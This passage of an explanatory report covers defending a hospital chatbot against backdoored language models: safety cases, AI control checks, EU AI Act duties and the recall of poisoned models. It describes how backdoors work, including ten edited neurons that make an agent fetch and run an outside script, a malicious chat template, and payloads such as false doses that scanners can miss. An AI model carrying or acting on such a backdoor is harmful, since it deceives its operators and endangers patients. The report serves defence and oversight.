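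An auditor could instead examine the weights without publishing them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, lets the EU's AI Office order companies to give it access to AI systems, but only those it supervises directly. The office can appoint independent experts to help. Companies that refuse an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Officials may use what they learn only to enforce the Act. But a hospital can't use these powers to have its own supplier examined.

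### What a safety case would argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Railways and nuclear plants have long used them. The hospital could argue either that its model hasn't been tampered with or that patients would be acceptably safe even if it had been.

Evidence that a model is clean is strongest when the concern is that someone altered it after publication. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, changed ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter agent. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the agent worked normally for three turns, until an ordinary error message made it download and run an outside script. Comparing its weights with the original file would have revealed even such a small edit. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in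 AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can spot unusual edits in the weights. But if the publisher trained the backdoor in from the start, the hospital has no clean original for comparison.

Results from a trigger scanner also need careful interpretation. *ToxScreen* covers a much wider range of model sizes than most studies, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. However, its payloads include suppressing refusals and slanting opinions but not false doses or stolen passwords, so a scanner's good score on it may not carry over to the hospital's main concerns. *ToxScreen* also found that some backdoored models had very unusual scores on tests of truthfulness. An unusual score is a reason to investigate, but a normal one is little reassurance, since the SilentCall models scored normally on such a test.

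The hospital can make the second argument without proving that the model is clean. Banerjee and Aarne describe AI control, which focuses on detecting and blocking harmful behaviour in use, even if uncertainty about the model is never resolved. They consider this and the other defences they discuss underdeveloped. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee writes that the main obstacle to ordinary security measures is putting them into practice, while auditing models and filtering data still need much more research. A safety case written today should therefore rely mostly on limits and checks around the model.

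The hospital can measure directly how well those checks work. On a test copy of the chatbot, staff could replace 300 correct doses with false ones and count how many get past the dose check. If none do, the rule of three puts the share missed below 1%, well under the 10% assumed in the table. The staff don't need to know any trigger, because they supply the payload themselves. The result depends on which false doses they choose. If they tested only tenfold overdoses, they would learn little about whether the check catches a dose that is dangerous only for someone with failing kidneys.

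The safety case also has to cover what happens when a check fails. At 190 false doses a year, a hospital that takes 30 days to notice the problem and switch off the chatbot exposes about 16 patients to a false dose. The hospital could measure this delay in a drill with a planted false answer and include the result as evidence.

Finally, the safety case should name the exact files it covers, including the chat template. In the Hugging Face attack, the template that activated the hidden program was uploaded days after the original files. A hospital that had checked the first version and then accepted the update would have had a safety case for a different model. Giving the model a new tool also calls for a new assessment, because the same weights can then do harm in more ways.

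### Who is responsible under current rules

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to model poisoning, which means attacks on pre-trained components used in training. The system's instructions must also state its accuracy, but a backdoored model can meet a stated average while harming the few people who trigger the backdoor.

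The main duty falls on the provider, which is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. If the hospital builds its chatbot on a downloaded model, the hospital will probably be the provider, and it will have to guard against tampering by the model's publisher, which is an outsider. If the hospital buys a finished chatbot, the seller is the provider, so the phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits poorly if the seller did the tampering.

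Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance weren't ready.

| System | Date the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |
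| Systems already in use on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products in the second group. A chatbot that advises on doses would probably belong there if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. One that only changes appointments probably wouldn't be high-risk, and neither would the programmer's coding agent. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay also covers organisations that only use high-risk systems, and that systems built to the future official standards will be presumed to comply.

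The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written about the draft law, says that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. On that reading, the dose check and the limits on tools should count towards compliance, even though they don't change the model.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025 and were not postponed by the 2026 amendment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses the cybersecurity rule for these developers in Article 55, which covers only models that pose systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones. Developers can choose to follow the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply, but its safety and security chapter is also limited to these models. Neither the rule nor the chapter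 covers someone who fine-tunes a small model at home and uploads it.

In the United States, much of the guidance is voluntary. The 2025 NIST taxonomy defines common terms for poisoning and its countermeasures but doesn't make anyone responsible for using the countermeasures. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft on applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration listed data poisoning among the threats that makers of AI-enabled medical devices should address. Its guidance isn't binding, but a separate law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan for vulnerabilities found after sale.

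### Withdrawing a model and telling users

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that learns its system breaks them will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell the organisations using it. An organisation that suspects a serious risk will have to stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Under these duties the seller would have to warn the hospital, but nobody would have to contact the patients who had already received bad advice.

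European data-protection law requires an organisation to tell people about a breach of their personal data if it is likely to put them at high risk. A patient whose record the chatbot sent to a stranger should therefore be told. If the chatbot gives the wrong dose for another patient, her data usually hasn't been breached, so that law wouldn't require the hospital to tell her, though national rules on medical errors might. The hospital should plan to warn both patients, since the second may still be taking the wrong dose.

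A malicious model can also remain available after one site removes it. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories by 29 November. But a file with the same hash as one of the malicious files was still available that day on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads. Copies that people had already downloaded also stayed on their computers. A useful warning therefore has to include the file's hash, so that other sites can find the file under another name and users can check whether they have it.

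Banerjee and Aarne recommend a US centre where leading AI developers and security agencies could share warnings about compromised models. A hospital running a small downloaded model would need access to something similar, because it might notice a backdoor before anyone else and might otherwise be slow to hear about one found elsewhere.

The hospital also needs something to use in the model's place. Marshall and colleagues told Microsoft's engineers to ask whether they could return to an earlier version of a model after an attack. An earlier version helps only if it predates the tampering. If the publisher planted the backdoor from the start, no version will help, and the hospital would need a model from an unrelated publisher, or enough staff to answer patients' questions until it finds one.
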